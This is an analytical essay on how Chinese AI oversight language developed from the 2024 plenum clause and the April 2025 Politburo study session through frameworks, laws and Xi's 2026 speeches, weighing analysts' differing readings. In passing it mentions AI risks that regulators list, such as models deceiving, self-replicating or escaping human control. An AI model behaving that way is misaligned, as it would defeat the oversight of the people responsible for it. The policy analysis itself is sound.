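The AI clause differs from a real slogan in the same Decision, "new quality productive forces", which means growth through advanced technology. That slogan had its own section, and ChinaTalk calls it the hottest policy buzzword in Beijing that year. The guide asks how officials should "understand" this kind of productive force and explains the theory at length. On AI, it asks why it is necessary to "establish" a regulatory system, and it calls the clause a "deployment" (部署), the Party's usual word for assigning work.

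The clause is therefore a loose work assignment. Other parts of the Decision are much more specific, calling for an environmental code, a law on ethnic solidarity and the replacement of a water fee with a tax. For AI, the Decision names no law or responsible agency, and the only deadline is 2029, which applies to the whole programme.

The clause's wording still commits officials to something. Hutong Research notes that the 2024 Decision weakened the 2013 pledge of a property tax law to a promise to "improve the taxation system" for real estate. Officials can claim to have improved a system after almost any change. The AI clause promises a new system, which is harder to claim, but a ministry could still gather the existing rules on algorithms and chatbots, add a technical standard and announce that China now had an AI safety regulatory system. Outsiders would then have to check what the rules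 required companies to test for, because the name could describe a system for detecting forbidden content or one for detecting a model that evades human control.

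## The April 2025 Politburo study session and seven readings of it

On 25 April 2025, nine months after the Central Committee adopted its clause on AI supervision, the Politburo held its second study session on AI. Its announced subject was strengthening the "development and supervision" (发展和监管) of AI. The first session, in 2018, was on the current state and trends of AI development, so supervision was new to the title. The word used for it, 监管, also appears in the 2024 clause. The headline on the official report gave supervision less prominence, calling for self-reliance, a focus on applications, and "healthy and orderly" development.

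Within about a week, DigiChina asked a group of specialists what the readout meant, and it published seven contributions. The contributors all worked from the same short text but reached noticeably different conclusions. Comparing them helps show which conclusions come from the text and which come from the reader.

### How the Party stages a study session

Party officials choose the lecturer and help shape the lecture. ChinaTalk reports that a professor who lectured in 2013 spent more than three months preparing, and that a lecture can have up to three dress rehearsals. Sessions usually confirm and spread the leader's existing views, though action sometimes follows. A session on military governance in July 2023 came before a purge of generals, and in 2021 the industry ministry quoted a 2019 session in its guidance on blockchain. The scholar Yiyi Lu, cited by DigiChina, says leaders also use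 the sessions to build consensus and improve their image.

The long preparation helps to explain the timing. DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, had released impressive AI models in December 2024 and January 2025. ChinaTalk calculates that if officials began planning in January, the session would have taken place around April. Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025) adds that no other topic in science and technology had received two sessions. The choice of subject is therefore good evidence that AI mattered to Xi, but DeepSeek's success is enough to explain that choice without any new worry about danger.

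Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) told its Party branches to read twelve texts in May, and the readout was third on the list. The first optional text was an essay by Gao Wen, the 2018 lecturer, with a subtitle that presented it as a guide to Xi's thinking on AI. The essay was about seizing the "historic opportunity" of AI, though one university's reading list is a small sample.

### What the readout contains

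Xinhua's Chinese report has about 930 characters, without the headline and punctuation. After some general remarks, Xi's speech takes up five subjects, with a paragraph for each:

| Passage | Characters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opening, lecture and general remarks | 358 | 39% |
| Basic research, chips and software | 112 | 12% |
| Data, industry and applications | 124 | 13% |
| Policy support, education and talent | 124 | 13% |
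| Risk and regulation | 96 | 10% |
| International cooperation | 112 | 12% |

The paragraph on risk is the shortest of the five, though only slightly. The three on building the industry are together almost four times as long. Length is only a rough guide to priorities, but here it matches the headline's emphasis.

The general remarks also contain an admission of weakness, the kind of passage Parton advises readers to look for first. Xi said that China still had shortcomings in basic theory and in "key core technologies". CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), the translation DigiChina recommended to its readers, omits this sentence but includes the next one, about facing gaps squarely. The bilingual version from CSIS includes both. A reader who has only the CSET version can miss that the weakness Xi admitted was technological. He did not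 describe China's safety rules as a weak point, though he did ask officials to improve the regulatory system.

### The wording in 2018 and 2025

| | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The risks | "potential risks" | "unprecedented risks and challenges" |
| What to do about them | analyse and prevent them | build systems for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Rules | establish and improve laws, institutions and ethics | speed up work on laws, policies, application standards and ethics |
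| The aim | AI that is anquan, reliable and controllable | the same |
| Other countries | no passage on cooperation | the whole final paragraph |

The passage on risk is about 75 words long in English translation in both years, but in 2025 it had its own paragraph in a much shorter readout. So the subject had become more prominent, but the leaders did not say much more about it in public.

Translators render two slightly different phrases of Xi's as "unprecedented", a strong word in English. He called the opportunities 前所未有 ("have never existed before") and the risks 前所未遇 ("nobody has met before"). The one-character difference may be only stylistic, but the phrase about risks literally describes how unfamiliar they are, and an unfamiliar risk isn't necessarily an enormous one.

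Forum contributors Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI wrote that the Chinese leadership had never before called AI risks "unprecedented". They may well be right about the exact phrase, but the idea had already appeared in texts for foreigners. The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 paired "huge opportunities" with risks that were "difficult to predict". In July 2024 the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* referred to "unprecedented challenges, especially in terms of safety and ethics". Xi's similar language in April 2025 was addressed to the Politburo and to the officials who would study the readout, which makes it better evidence about domestic policy than a declaration for foreign guests.

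The call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response is the more important change because it describes things an office could build. Like the 2024 clause, it does not specify which dangers officials should look for.

### Four analysts, four baselines

Several of the forum's apparent disagreements arise because the contributors compared the readout with different things.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment compared Xi's remarks at the session with his earlier statements. He found the language on risk especially strong and called it Xi's "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date". The phrase "unprecedented risks" is more direct than the "potential risks" of 2018. But the 2023 initiative, which Xi himself introduced, included a request that developers keep AI under human control, and that identifies a danger more directly than either phrase. Singer's claim is safest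 if it refers only to what Xi had said to a domestic audience.

Wagner and Zhou drew more comparisons, using the 2018 session, the 2024 clause, and lower-level texts including the 2021 ethics norms and a national emergency plan revised in February 2025. The norms and the plan both mention mechanisms similar to those Xi asked for. Wagner and Zhou agreed with Singer that the language was stronger and more detailed, but concluded that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" China's existing position. They also noted that Xi named no technology and described no dangerous scenario. They considered it plausible but unconfirmed that frontier AI risk had been on the agenda.

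Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little the Party's message had changed since 2018, even though AI had changed enormously. She found no mention in the 2025 readout of large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), AI agents or AGI. The 2018 readout strengthens her point. In it, Xi referred to deep learning and "autonomous operation" as features of the new AI, and the 2025 text has no technical description of that kind.

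Toner's observation is correct, but it is hard to infer the leaders' interests from it, because a fuller version of a speech sometimes comes out after the readout. For example, *Xi Jinping's Speech to the Politburo Study Session on the Digital Economy* (Xi, 2022) translates what the journal *Qiushi* called the "main part" of a speech, published three months after the session. Concordia AI reports that four days after the AI session, Xi visited a Shanghai start-up centre that concentrates on large models. So he was interested in them that week, regardless of what the editors left out of the readout. Toner herself called the readout only "one brief glimpse" and pointed out that Chinese regulators had been busy with generative AI.

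Kevin Neville, a writer and researcher, thought that treating China's AI policy as exceptional hid the pressures that all large governments face, such as economic volatility and shifting alliances. If most leaders promote AI while warning about it, we learn little about Xi in particular when he does the same. This is a useful caution, but Neville cites no other government's statements in his short contribution, so he does not show how typical Xi's words were.

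These four readings are compatible. Xi could speak more strongly than before and still keep the same aim, avoid mentioning language models and sound much like other heads of government. Quoting only Singer or only Toner would suggest a dispute about the facts, when the two were mostly comparing Xi's remarks with different baselines.

### Disputes about the words

The contributors also read some of the words differently. Neville grouped "controllability" with self-reliance, as a response to American limits on chip exports. Wagner and Zhou treated "safe, reliable, and controllable" as language about AI safety. Xi used the word in two passages. Neville is right about the passage on chips, but the one on risk also mentions early warning and ethics, which supports Wagner and Zhou's reading.

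Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute concluded more boldly from the phrase "paradigm shift" that policymakers seemed to tacitly support AGI, provided it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms. In her translation, Xi wanted AI to "lead a paradigm shift in scientific research". She noted that foreign AI researchers have long used the phrase for leaps in what AI can do, and that it was becoming more common in official Chinese writing.

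The Chinese phrase 科研范式变革 refers to a change in how people do science. ChinaTalk reads it as a reference to "AI for science", the use of AI as a research tool. A government can want AI to speed up chemistry without having any view on superhuman machines. Costigan had other evidence, including a March *People's Daily* article that used "paradigm shift" in several senses, one of them close to Silicon Valley's. Her general conclusion may be right, but this sentence in the readout is weak evidence for it.

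### What the contributors already believed

Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute saw the session mainly as a response to the United States. He wrote that the leadership probably saw falling behind in AI as an "existential threat", and that the call for independent chips and software was a direct response to it. He expected a planned American rule on exports of AI technology to isolate China further, and summed up the Politburo's attitude as "game on for AI supremacy".

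Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, also saw competition with America but thought China expected to win it by getting AI into wide use. In her view, the leaders would support the industry and leave breakthroughs largely to the market, and were not racing towards "the elusive artificial general intelligence". She thought DeepSeek's success had not changed this approach.

The readout supports much of both Loke's and Costigan's accounts. Xi wanted to "win superiority" in AI, in CSET's translation, and the headline stresses applications. But the readout does not mention AGI, so Loke's confidence that China is not racing towards it and Costigan's view that Beijing would tolerate it must both come from elsewhere. ChinaTalk considered the same question and found only "a continuation of ambiguity".

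Singer thought Xi's instructions signalled "imminent regulatory action", and Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* also predicted tighter rules in the coming years. Concordia's Wagner and Zhou were less sure, because the bodies that write technical standards already had detailed work plans, and a speech might not make them work any faster. This disagreement is about how the Chinese bureaucracy responds to its leaders, so rereading the paragraph will not settle it.

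Singer also concluded that China's AI safety movement was gaining momentum, though he called it a minority position. He thought the readout lent credibility to the China AI Safety and Development Association. Leading Chinese institutions had launched the association at a summit in France that February, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). ChinaTalk noticed that the association's papers also mentioned early warning, specifically of catastrophic or existential risks. But it regarded the association as mostly a place for talking to foreigners, and thought the 2024 clause had not yet led to anything substantive.

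Professional interests probably affected what people noticed. Only two of the seven contributions, one by Singer and one by Wagner and Zhou, quote the words "unprecedented risks and challenges". Singer had just co-written a paper on AI safety with two members of Concordia AI. People who study a subject are more likely to spot a change in it, so there is nothing improper in this. But the forum's agreement that the risk language was notable comes from a small group of people who know one another's work.

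Publications that focus on other subjects barely discussed the paragraph on risk. The newsletter Sinocism highlighted the passages on chips, applications and international cooperation, and described the meeting as bad news for the American chipmaker Nvidia and good news for its Chinese rival Huawei. It concluded that the United States and China could no longer reverse their move toward separate AI systems. It included the paragraph on risk in its full translation but did not discuss it.

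Trivium China, a research firm, predicted a wave of government support and warned that overexcited local officials would waste money on weak companies. Its summary of Xi's demands includes regulations and standards but does not mention risk.

Jamestown Foundation's *Stabilization and 'Struggle'* covered early warning and emergency response in half a sentence. It presented the session as part of Beijing's preparation for a long confrontation with the United States, and linked AI to the Party's concept of "struggle" (斗争). That word does not appear in the AI readout. It comes from a Politburo meeting on the economy held earlier the same day. The same leaders attended both, so it is reasonable to read the two together, but the link between "struggle" and AI is Jamestown's.

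All these readers agree that the leaders gave AI a very high priority and wanted China to depend less on foreign technology. None claims that Xi put safety/security ahead of development. Analysts who follow only AI safety specialists will probably overestimate how prominent the risk paragraph was, and those who read only the business newsletters may not know it exists.

### What the choice of lecturer can show

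Geopolitechs describes Zheng Nanning, the session's lecturer, as a pioneer of Chinese AI. He helped found an institute for AI and robotics at Xi'an Jiaotong University in 1986, later became the university's president, and started a national competition for self-driving vehicles. He mainly researches pattern recognition and computer vision, which is the use of machines to interpret images.

Zheng is not a specialist in large language models and, as Concordia AI notes, has rarely discussed them in public. Toner saw his selection as further evidence that recent developments did not especially interest the Politburo. Concordia AI drew the milder conclusion that the leaders were looking at AI more broadly.

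ChinaTalk inferred almost the opposite about risk, pointing out that both experts who had briefed the Politburo on AI had spoken publicly about its dangers. It compared Xi's chosen experts to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who warn of catastrophe, rather than to Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of such warnings.

Neither inference is strong. Computer vision was an ordinary background for a senior Chinese AI professor. Tan Tieniu, who lectured the legislature's Standing Committee on AI in 2018, was also a professor of computer vision and pattern recognition. DigiChina published his lecture as Tan (2018), *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*. Officials who want an eminent and politically reliable academic will tend to pick someone who became known before large language models existed. Zheng had been a delegate to three Party Congresses. Since officials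 go over the lecture beforehand, he could have talked about language models for an hour without being an expert on them.

ChinaTalk's comparison with Hinton and Bengio also goes too far. Gao Wen's paper on the dangers of AGI came out in 2021, so it cannot explain why the Party chose him in 2018. Zheng's warnings are much more general. He has called AI a double-edged sword, said that technology has caused disasters, and asked for philosophers and lawyers to help with the risks. He has also listed giving machines "self-awareness" and emotions among the field's great challenges, as a goal for researchers. Someone preoccupied with loss of control would probably have described that goal more warily.

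The Party could have chosen a lecturer much closer to the debate on frontier AI risk. Xue Lan, who chaired the committee behind the 2021 ethics norms, had already lectured at three study sessions, most recently in 2019 on emergency management. Choosing him for the AI session would have been a surprise and fairly good evidence of interest in frontier risk. The choice of Zheng is only slight evidence against such interest, because the planners might have had many other reasons to prefer an engineer.

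Zheng's career fits the rest of the readout better than it fits either theory about risk. ChinaTalk notes that he works on robotics and industrial automation, has long promoted training AI talent, and has argued since 2016 for pursuing basic research and practical applications together. Xi asked for all of these in his speech.

### Whose "public good"?

In the final paragraph of the readout, Xi said that AI could be an "international public good" that benefits humanity. Singer thought the phrase was "directly borrowed" from international statements on AI safety, citing one that scientists had signed in Venice the previous September. If he is right, ideas from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists reached Xi's speech within eight months, which would be evidence that such meetings work.

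The phrase could plausibly have travelled from the Venice meeting to the readout. The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that brings together leading scientists from China and the West. Xue Lan joined remotely, and ChinaTalk reports that he had earlier been lead author of a report on the same theme. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), which Singer co-authored, took up the idea again in March 2025. The phrase was therefore familiar both to people who advise the Chinese government and to the analyst who recognised it in the readout.

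But the scientists were calling AI safety a public good, while Xi was calling AI itself one. In economics, a public good is something that benefits everyone and that nobody can keep others from enjoying, such as clean air. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) argued that loss of control or malicious use could harm all of humanity, so every country gains when any country reduces the danger. It called for independent audits, and for governments eventually to prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe. Xi was describing a useful technology that China can share. In the sentences that follow, he wanted to help countries in the Global South build up their technology and to narrow the "global intelligence divide".

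The Chinese wording differs too. The official Chinese version of the Venice statement, reproduced in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), calls AI safety a 全球公共产品, a "global" public good. Xi said 国际公共产品, an "international" one. Xinhua's English report translated this as "global public good", and Concordia AI, Loke and Singer used that version. CSET and CSIS translated it as "international". ChinaTalk treats the difference as significant and suggests that an "international" good may go to some countries on better terms than to others. That may be reading too much into one adjective, but the mismatch weakens the case for direct borrowing.

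The Party had also used the phrase itself in October 2022, almost two years before the Venice meeting, when a Party Congress spokesman described the Belt and Road programme as an "international public good" (Xinhua, *BRI already a popular international public good*, 2022). A drafter who wanted to present Chinese technology as a gift to poorer countries could easily have applied the same label to AI.

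The rest of the paragraph also reuses diplomatic language. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Attends the High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building* (2024) had already combined the "intelligence divide" with help for the Global South. Xi's closing wish for a governance framework with "broad consensus" (具有广泛共识) repeats a clause of the 2023 initiative almost word for word, with "global" in place of "AI". Since these two neighbouring sentences reuse the foreign ministry's stock phrases, the one about a public good probably does too. The paragraph also fits well with Sinocism's explanation that it was a clever reply to the planned American rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and restricted the computing power each could obtain.

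If the scientists did influence the speech, their influence is more likely to show in the paragraph on risk. The Venice statement asked governments to create authorities that can detect and respond to AI incidents, to set early-warning thresholds and to prepare contingency plans. Its Chinese version uses the words 监测 (monitoring), 预警 (early warning) and 应急 (emergency), all of which appear in Xi's sentence. These words are a closer match than "public good", in both wording and purpose. But Chinese officials use the same words for floods and epidemics, and the speech's drafters could have taken them from the emergency plan that the government had revised two months earlier.

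## What the Party and state did after these lines, 2024 to 2026

Several analysts made forecasts based on the 2024 clause and the April 2025 study session, and these can now be tested. In January 2025 Concordia AI wrote that the plenum's provision on AI oversight "will certainly be implemented", but did not know whether this would advance a national AI law or change which institutions are in charge. After the study session, Singer told DigiChina that Xi's instructions signalled "imminent regulatory action". In the same forum, Wagner and Zhou doubted that the speech would make officials work much faster. In 2024 Sheehan had chosen a new or strengthened AI safety institution as his indicator.

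These forecasts are easy to score too generously because Chinese agencies publish a great deal about AI. A later document strongly confirms a forecast only if it is binding, it deals with more than forbidden content, and there is some sign that the Party's words led to it.

### What already existed in July 2024

When the Central Committee adopted its clause, regulators could already keep an AI model off the market. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, the developer of a public chatbot or image generator must register it with the government. Concordia AI reports that officials get access to the model before release and check its performance, and that both provincial and national regulators must approve it. By the end of 2024, regulators had registered 302 systems, 238 of them that year.

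Companies must also test their models against a bank of questions based on a technical document that TC260, the standards committee, published in February 2024. The questions cover discrimination, commercial violations and content that violates "core socialist values". The same document refers to "long-term risks" such as deception and self-replication, so TC260 was writing about loss of control five months before the plenum. Officials could carry out much of the plenum's clause, perhaps without creating a new agency, by adding questions about weapons or escape from human control to tests that companies already have to pass.

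Work on a national AI law also began before the clause appeared. In May 2024 the State Council's annual work plan listed the law as under preparation, and the legislature mentioned "legislative projects" on AI. In July, according to Concordia AI, an official in the legislature signalled that lawmakers would move gradually, by applying existing regulations flexibly or passing minor laws. If China eventually passes a comprehensive law, the plenum may still have contributed to it.

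### The first safety framework and its standards

TC260 published its voluntary safety framework in September 2024, within two months of the plenum, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the clause produced it. The *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) says in its opening paragraph that TC260 wrote it to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. TC260 may have preferred to cite the initiative because it was also writing for foreigners.

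The document listed graver dangers than the Decision did. It warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It suggested that developers keep sensitive data about such weapons out of a model's training and get better at tracing what people use the system for.

The 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework says little about loss of control. It classes it as an ethical risk, alongside discrimination and changing attitudes to work and having children. To address ethical risks, it recommends checking data and outputs for discrimination and giving AI systems in key sectors emergency controls. These measures offer engineers little guidance on how to deal with a model that might copy itself.

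TC260 also proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a threshold, and requiring safety protection for them from design to maintenance. This would cover the most capable models, whereas the 2023 rules apply to those the public can use.

A framework like this has its effect mostly through the technical standards that follow it. In January 2025 TC260 published a draft list of such standards, covering loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, among other risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe the list as a map for implementing the framework and report that some standards on labelling AI-generated content had taken effect by October. Labels help against deception but don't address weapons or loss of control.

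Concordia AI reports that 17 companies, including Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, agreed in December 2024 to safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. The commitments included research on "frontier safety and security" but set no timetable for it.

### Two developments in February 2025

In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in Paris. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, describe it as a network of existing universities and research centres that mainly represents China abroad and also advises the government. This is much looser than a government laboratory like the British one, which is what MIRI's description, "China's own AI safety institute", suggests. The association does not test models itself, though some of its members do. Its telephone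 number and address are at Tsinghua University. Its leaders credibly claim government support, but their exact relationship with the government is unclear.

The association's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, puts development first and calls it a research network.

Singer and colleagues trace the association's origins to a few Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI in the late 2010s, and then to the Bletchley summit and the British and American institutes that followed. They think the government backed the association mainly to gain a part in international discussions. On this account, the plenum had little to do with its creation. Still, the association is unusual among the newer national institutes in focusing on catastrophic risks, so it gave the Chinese experts most worried about those risks a better platform.

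Singer and colleagues proposed the World AI Conference of July 2025 as an early test of the association's domestic influence. MIRI, which was looking for encouraging statements, chose a line from Premier Li Qiang's speech there that calls for a global governance framework with "broad consensus" but mentions no particular danger.

In the same month, China revised the National Emergency Response Plan, which Wagner and Zhou later cited as a precedent for Xi's April request. Such a plan is mainly a set of instructions for officials handling a crisis, not a safety rule for AI developers. The revision came two months before the April session, so the session cannot have caused it. The plenum might have caused it, because the AI clause belongs to an item that begins with major emergencies and disaster relief, but nobody has shown a direct link.

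### Version 2.0 of the framework

TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre released a second version of the framework in September 2025, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. It is still voluntary and covers nearly thirty risks. Experts from companies such as Alibaba and Huawei helped to write it. Sheehan and Singer find that the three main changes are more material on open-source models (which anyone can download and alter), on jobs and on catastrophe.

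The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 warned that extremists might learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI systems. It also added a list of principles for trustworthy AI that put human control first. For "extreme situations", it recommended "circuit breakers and one-click control", which is more specific than the 2024 version's general request for emergency controls on AI systems in key sectors. Its remedies for open-source models were weaker. It warned that criminals could turn such models into malicious ones, but proposed only better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another.

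Sheehan and Singer believe the framework is mainly meant for a Chinese audience. The regulators released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, although they could have waited a few days for the United Nations General Assembly. Ten days later, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. The timing of the release and the work on a standard are good reasons to treat the framework as more than diplomacy.

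Xi's speech in April did not necessarily produce the second version, which came a year after the first, as one would expect of a planned update. Sheehan asked some of the people involved what its stronger language on safety reflected. He recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that they told him the subject was on the agenda but "we don't know what we think about it". So even a detailed official text on loss of control may come from a government that has not decided how seriously to take that risk.

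### Binding law and rules, October 2025 to April 2026

On 28 October 2025 the legislature's Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law and added an article on AI, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The article mostly commits the state to supporting research, algorithms, training data and computing power, but also to improving ethical norms and strengthening "risk monitoring and assessment and safety/security oversight" (风险监测评估和安全监管).

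This article is the clearest trace of the Party's lines in a statute. Its last four characters, 安全监管, also appear in the plenum's clause, and "monitoring" recalls Xi's request in April, but these words are common in Chinese regulation. The Cyberspace Administration had published a first draft of the amendment in 2022, so the Party's lines on AI did not start the process, though they may explain why lawmakers added this article. The article gives AI companies no specific duty and sets no penalty, so a company cannot break it, though an agency could cite it when issuing stricter rules.

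The next important rules did bind companies. In April 2026 regulators finalised a regulation on AI that imitates human companionship. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that it deals with addiction, effects on minors and psychosis related to AI use. These harms go well beyond political content, so Hutong Research's 2024 description of Chinese regulation as "content-centric" is no longer complete. They are also very different from the risks of weapons or loss of control.

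Sheehan thought the regulation fit the same pattern as China's treatment of the internet. The state first controls speech, then uses the technology to improve the economy, and only later governs its wider social effects. He thought AI was just entering the last phase. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official responsible for China policy, agreed that broader regulation had to come, because the authorities had eventually found financial and social risks in internet companies too. By their reasoning, stricter rules on AI would be likely even if the Central Committee had never adopted its clause.

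In the same conversation, Sheehan mentioned a new working group on AI safety/security standards, set up early in 2026 under Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Lab, which Sheehan regards as one of the more safety-minded organisations in China. But he thought Chinese companies' testing for frontier risks was far below the American level, partly because they spent so much effort complying with government rules about other things.

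### Which phrases survived

The Central Committee adopted its recommendations for the 2026–2030 plan in October 2025, six months after the study session. Those recommendations are the best check on whether the leadership as a whole took up Xi's wording. The table compares the AI governance measures proposed in four texts.

| | July 2024 Decision | April 2025 readout | October 2025 recommendations | July 2026 speech |
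|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | "institute oversight systems" | improve the regulatory system | "strengthen AI governance" | no separate phrase |
| Rules | none listed | laws, policies, application standards, ethics | the same four, in the same order | laws and regulations |
| Monitoring, early warning, emergency response | no | yes | no | yes |
| Aim | AI safety/security | AI that is anquan, reliable and controllable | none stated | AI "always under human control" |

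The recommendations repeated one phrase from April almost exactly, the list of laws, policies, standards and ethics (相关法律法规、政策制度、应用规范、伦理准则). They left out Xi's call to speed up work on these measures. They also replaced the plenum's "AI safety oversight" with "AI governance", which is broader and milder, and put the sentence after a passage on spreading AI through the economy.

In the part on national security, however, the drafters listed AI among the emerging fields where China should build its capacity, along with networks, data, biology, nuclear affairs and space. The Party's 2024 study guide had not included AI in its list of sixteen security fields. The recommendations therefore give mixed support to the expectation that the 2024 clause would become a fixed slogan. They gave AI a firmer place under national security but did not keep the clause's wording in the sentence on governance.

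In July 2026, nine months after the drafters left out monitoring and early warning, the whole phrase returned in Xi's speech to the World AI Conference. CCTV News, the state broadcaster, published a passage containing the same three terms (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系) that CSET had translated in April 2025 as "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response". The omission in October 2025 probably meant only that the drafters were short of space, though an analyst at the time might also have concluded that the leaders had lost interest.

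### Xi's language in 2026

Xi's statements on AI over the winter were mostly favourable. In November 2025 the Politburo held a study session on governing the internet. CSET's *Strengthen the Long-Term Mechanism for Online Ecosystem Governance* concludes that Xi seemed to see AI more as a help to the Party's control of online discussion than as a threat to it. If so, concern about content security is less likely to explain his later warnings. Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026) reports that on 20 January he compared AI to the great technological changes of the past.

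Xi also gave warnings in those months. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS told DigiChina that he had raised the danger of loss of control at a Politburo study session in January, while discussing future technologies in general. On 8 July he told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes a change in tone, from warning that AI might go wrong to suggesting that it already is. UDN, a Taiwanese news site, quoted a passage from the 8 July speech on AI's vigorous growth and the pressure on China to keep up.

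On 17 July, Xi gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Arcesati considers the speech's reference to loss of control (失控) his first known use of the term specifically for AI. The term is much less ambiguous than "controllable". Xi also asked officials and other countries to take "inherent and secondary" risks (内生和衍生风险) seriously, prevent abuse and malicious use, and always keep AI under human control. In the corresponding passage of April 2025, he had wanted AI to be "anquan, reliable and controllable". The new ending about human control comes from the experts' ethics norms of 2021 and Xi's own initiative of 2023.

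Arcesati thought that "inherent" risks might refer to safety flaws in the design of models. But TC260's 2024 framework uses "inherent" for a mixed group of problems, including bias, leaked data and interrupted chip supplies, and puts AI that seizes control from humans in a different group. If Xi's drafters borrowed the term from such documents, it is weak evidence of concern about loss of control. Xi's use of 失控 ("loss of control") is much stronger evidence of that concern.

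Arcesati was not sure that China's leaders share the worries of the international AI safety community. The day before the speech, the Party's main theoretical journal had published an essay that interpreted human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. In that sense, people can lose control by relying too much on AI, even if it follows every instruction.

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group gave more weight to where the risks appeared in the speech. She wrote that leaders used to leave safety to the end or mention it alongside other subjects, and that Xi had now given it a prominent place. She suggested that Chinese officials had treated the safety of the models themselves as a distant problem while China's models were behind, and took it more seriously as the models approached the frontier. China would also gain from showing foreign customers that it shared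 their concerns. Lu could not tell whether the change was strategic or opportunistic.

Xinhua's official summary, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), supports both possibilities. It puts human control under the second observation, on risk, where Xi also urged all sides to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, evidently a complaint about American export limits. The warning about control was therefore part of a diplomatic argument, as it had been in 2023, but that doesn't make it insincere. Xi was also more specific in 2026 than he needed to be.

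State media took up the new wording. CCTV News used the phrase on human control as its headline. Two days after the speech, Xinhua published a commentary titled with another of Xi's phrases, "strengthen risk awareness, ensure that AI is secure and controllable" (强化风险意识 确保安全可控). On 1 December, the *People's Daily* also quoted those words in a theory article, which described security and controllability as an increasingly important precondition for high-quality AI development. One would expect this repetition from an emerging tifa, but also after any major speech by Xi, and a few months of it are not enough to tell the two apart.

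### From words to measures in autumn 2026

The government had decided to speed up AI legislation before Xi spoke in Shanghai. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), published on 5 July, was already based on this intention. On 31 July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, promised faster progress on an "AI Law", according to the technology site IT Home.

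Meanwhile, local legislatures had started to write their own rules. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), in Xinhua's magazine Liaowang, described these as exploratory steps towards a more forward-looking 安全监管法规制度 for AI. This is the closest wording to the plenum's in the 2026 texts, and adds only 法规 ("laws and regulations"). The magazine may have been echoing the Decision or just using the obvious name for the subject.

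Li Qiang chaired a meeting of the State Council on 16 October to review the campaign to spread AI through the economy. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国常会：加强风险研判评估 守牢AI安全底线* takes its headline from the final sentence, in which the ministers called for better risk assessment and for holding the "bottom line" of AI safety/security. Most of the passage before it concerns computing power, data and practical uses. The ministers also wanted measures graded by risk and suited to each industry. TC260's second framework had proposed very similar measures a year earlier, so this may be a technical idea that reached the cabinet.

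On the same day, the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, covering large models, agents and computing clusters. Exporters had to register at once, while the public could comment on the full list until 15 November. A commerce ministry spokesman warned that "non-state actors" or malicious groups could use the technologies to harm national security and "the common security of humanity".

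Sheehan had suggested in May that Beijing worried less than Washington about non-state attackers. Gewirtz and ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, disagreed, and the ministry's stated reason gives them some support. But the controls do not apply to technology that companies have already made public as open-source software or in academic papers, and a terrorist would find it easier to download such a model than to buy one under an export contract. Keeping valuable knowledge in China explains the design of the controls at least as well as the ministry's reason does. When Arcesati discussed possible restrictions in July, she could not tell which motive was behind them either.

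The Central Committee met again from 26 to 29 October. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) shows that the meeting was about discipline within the Party, so it was not a natural occasion for AI policy.

At a press conference on the new five-year plan on 3 November, NDRC official Wang Ruomeng promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Caixin pointed out the next day that China still had no unified national law on AI.

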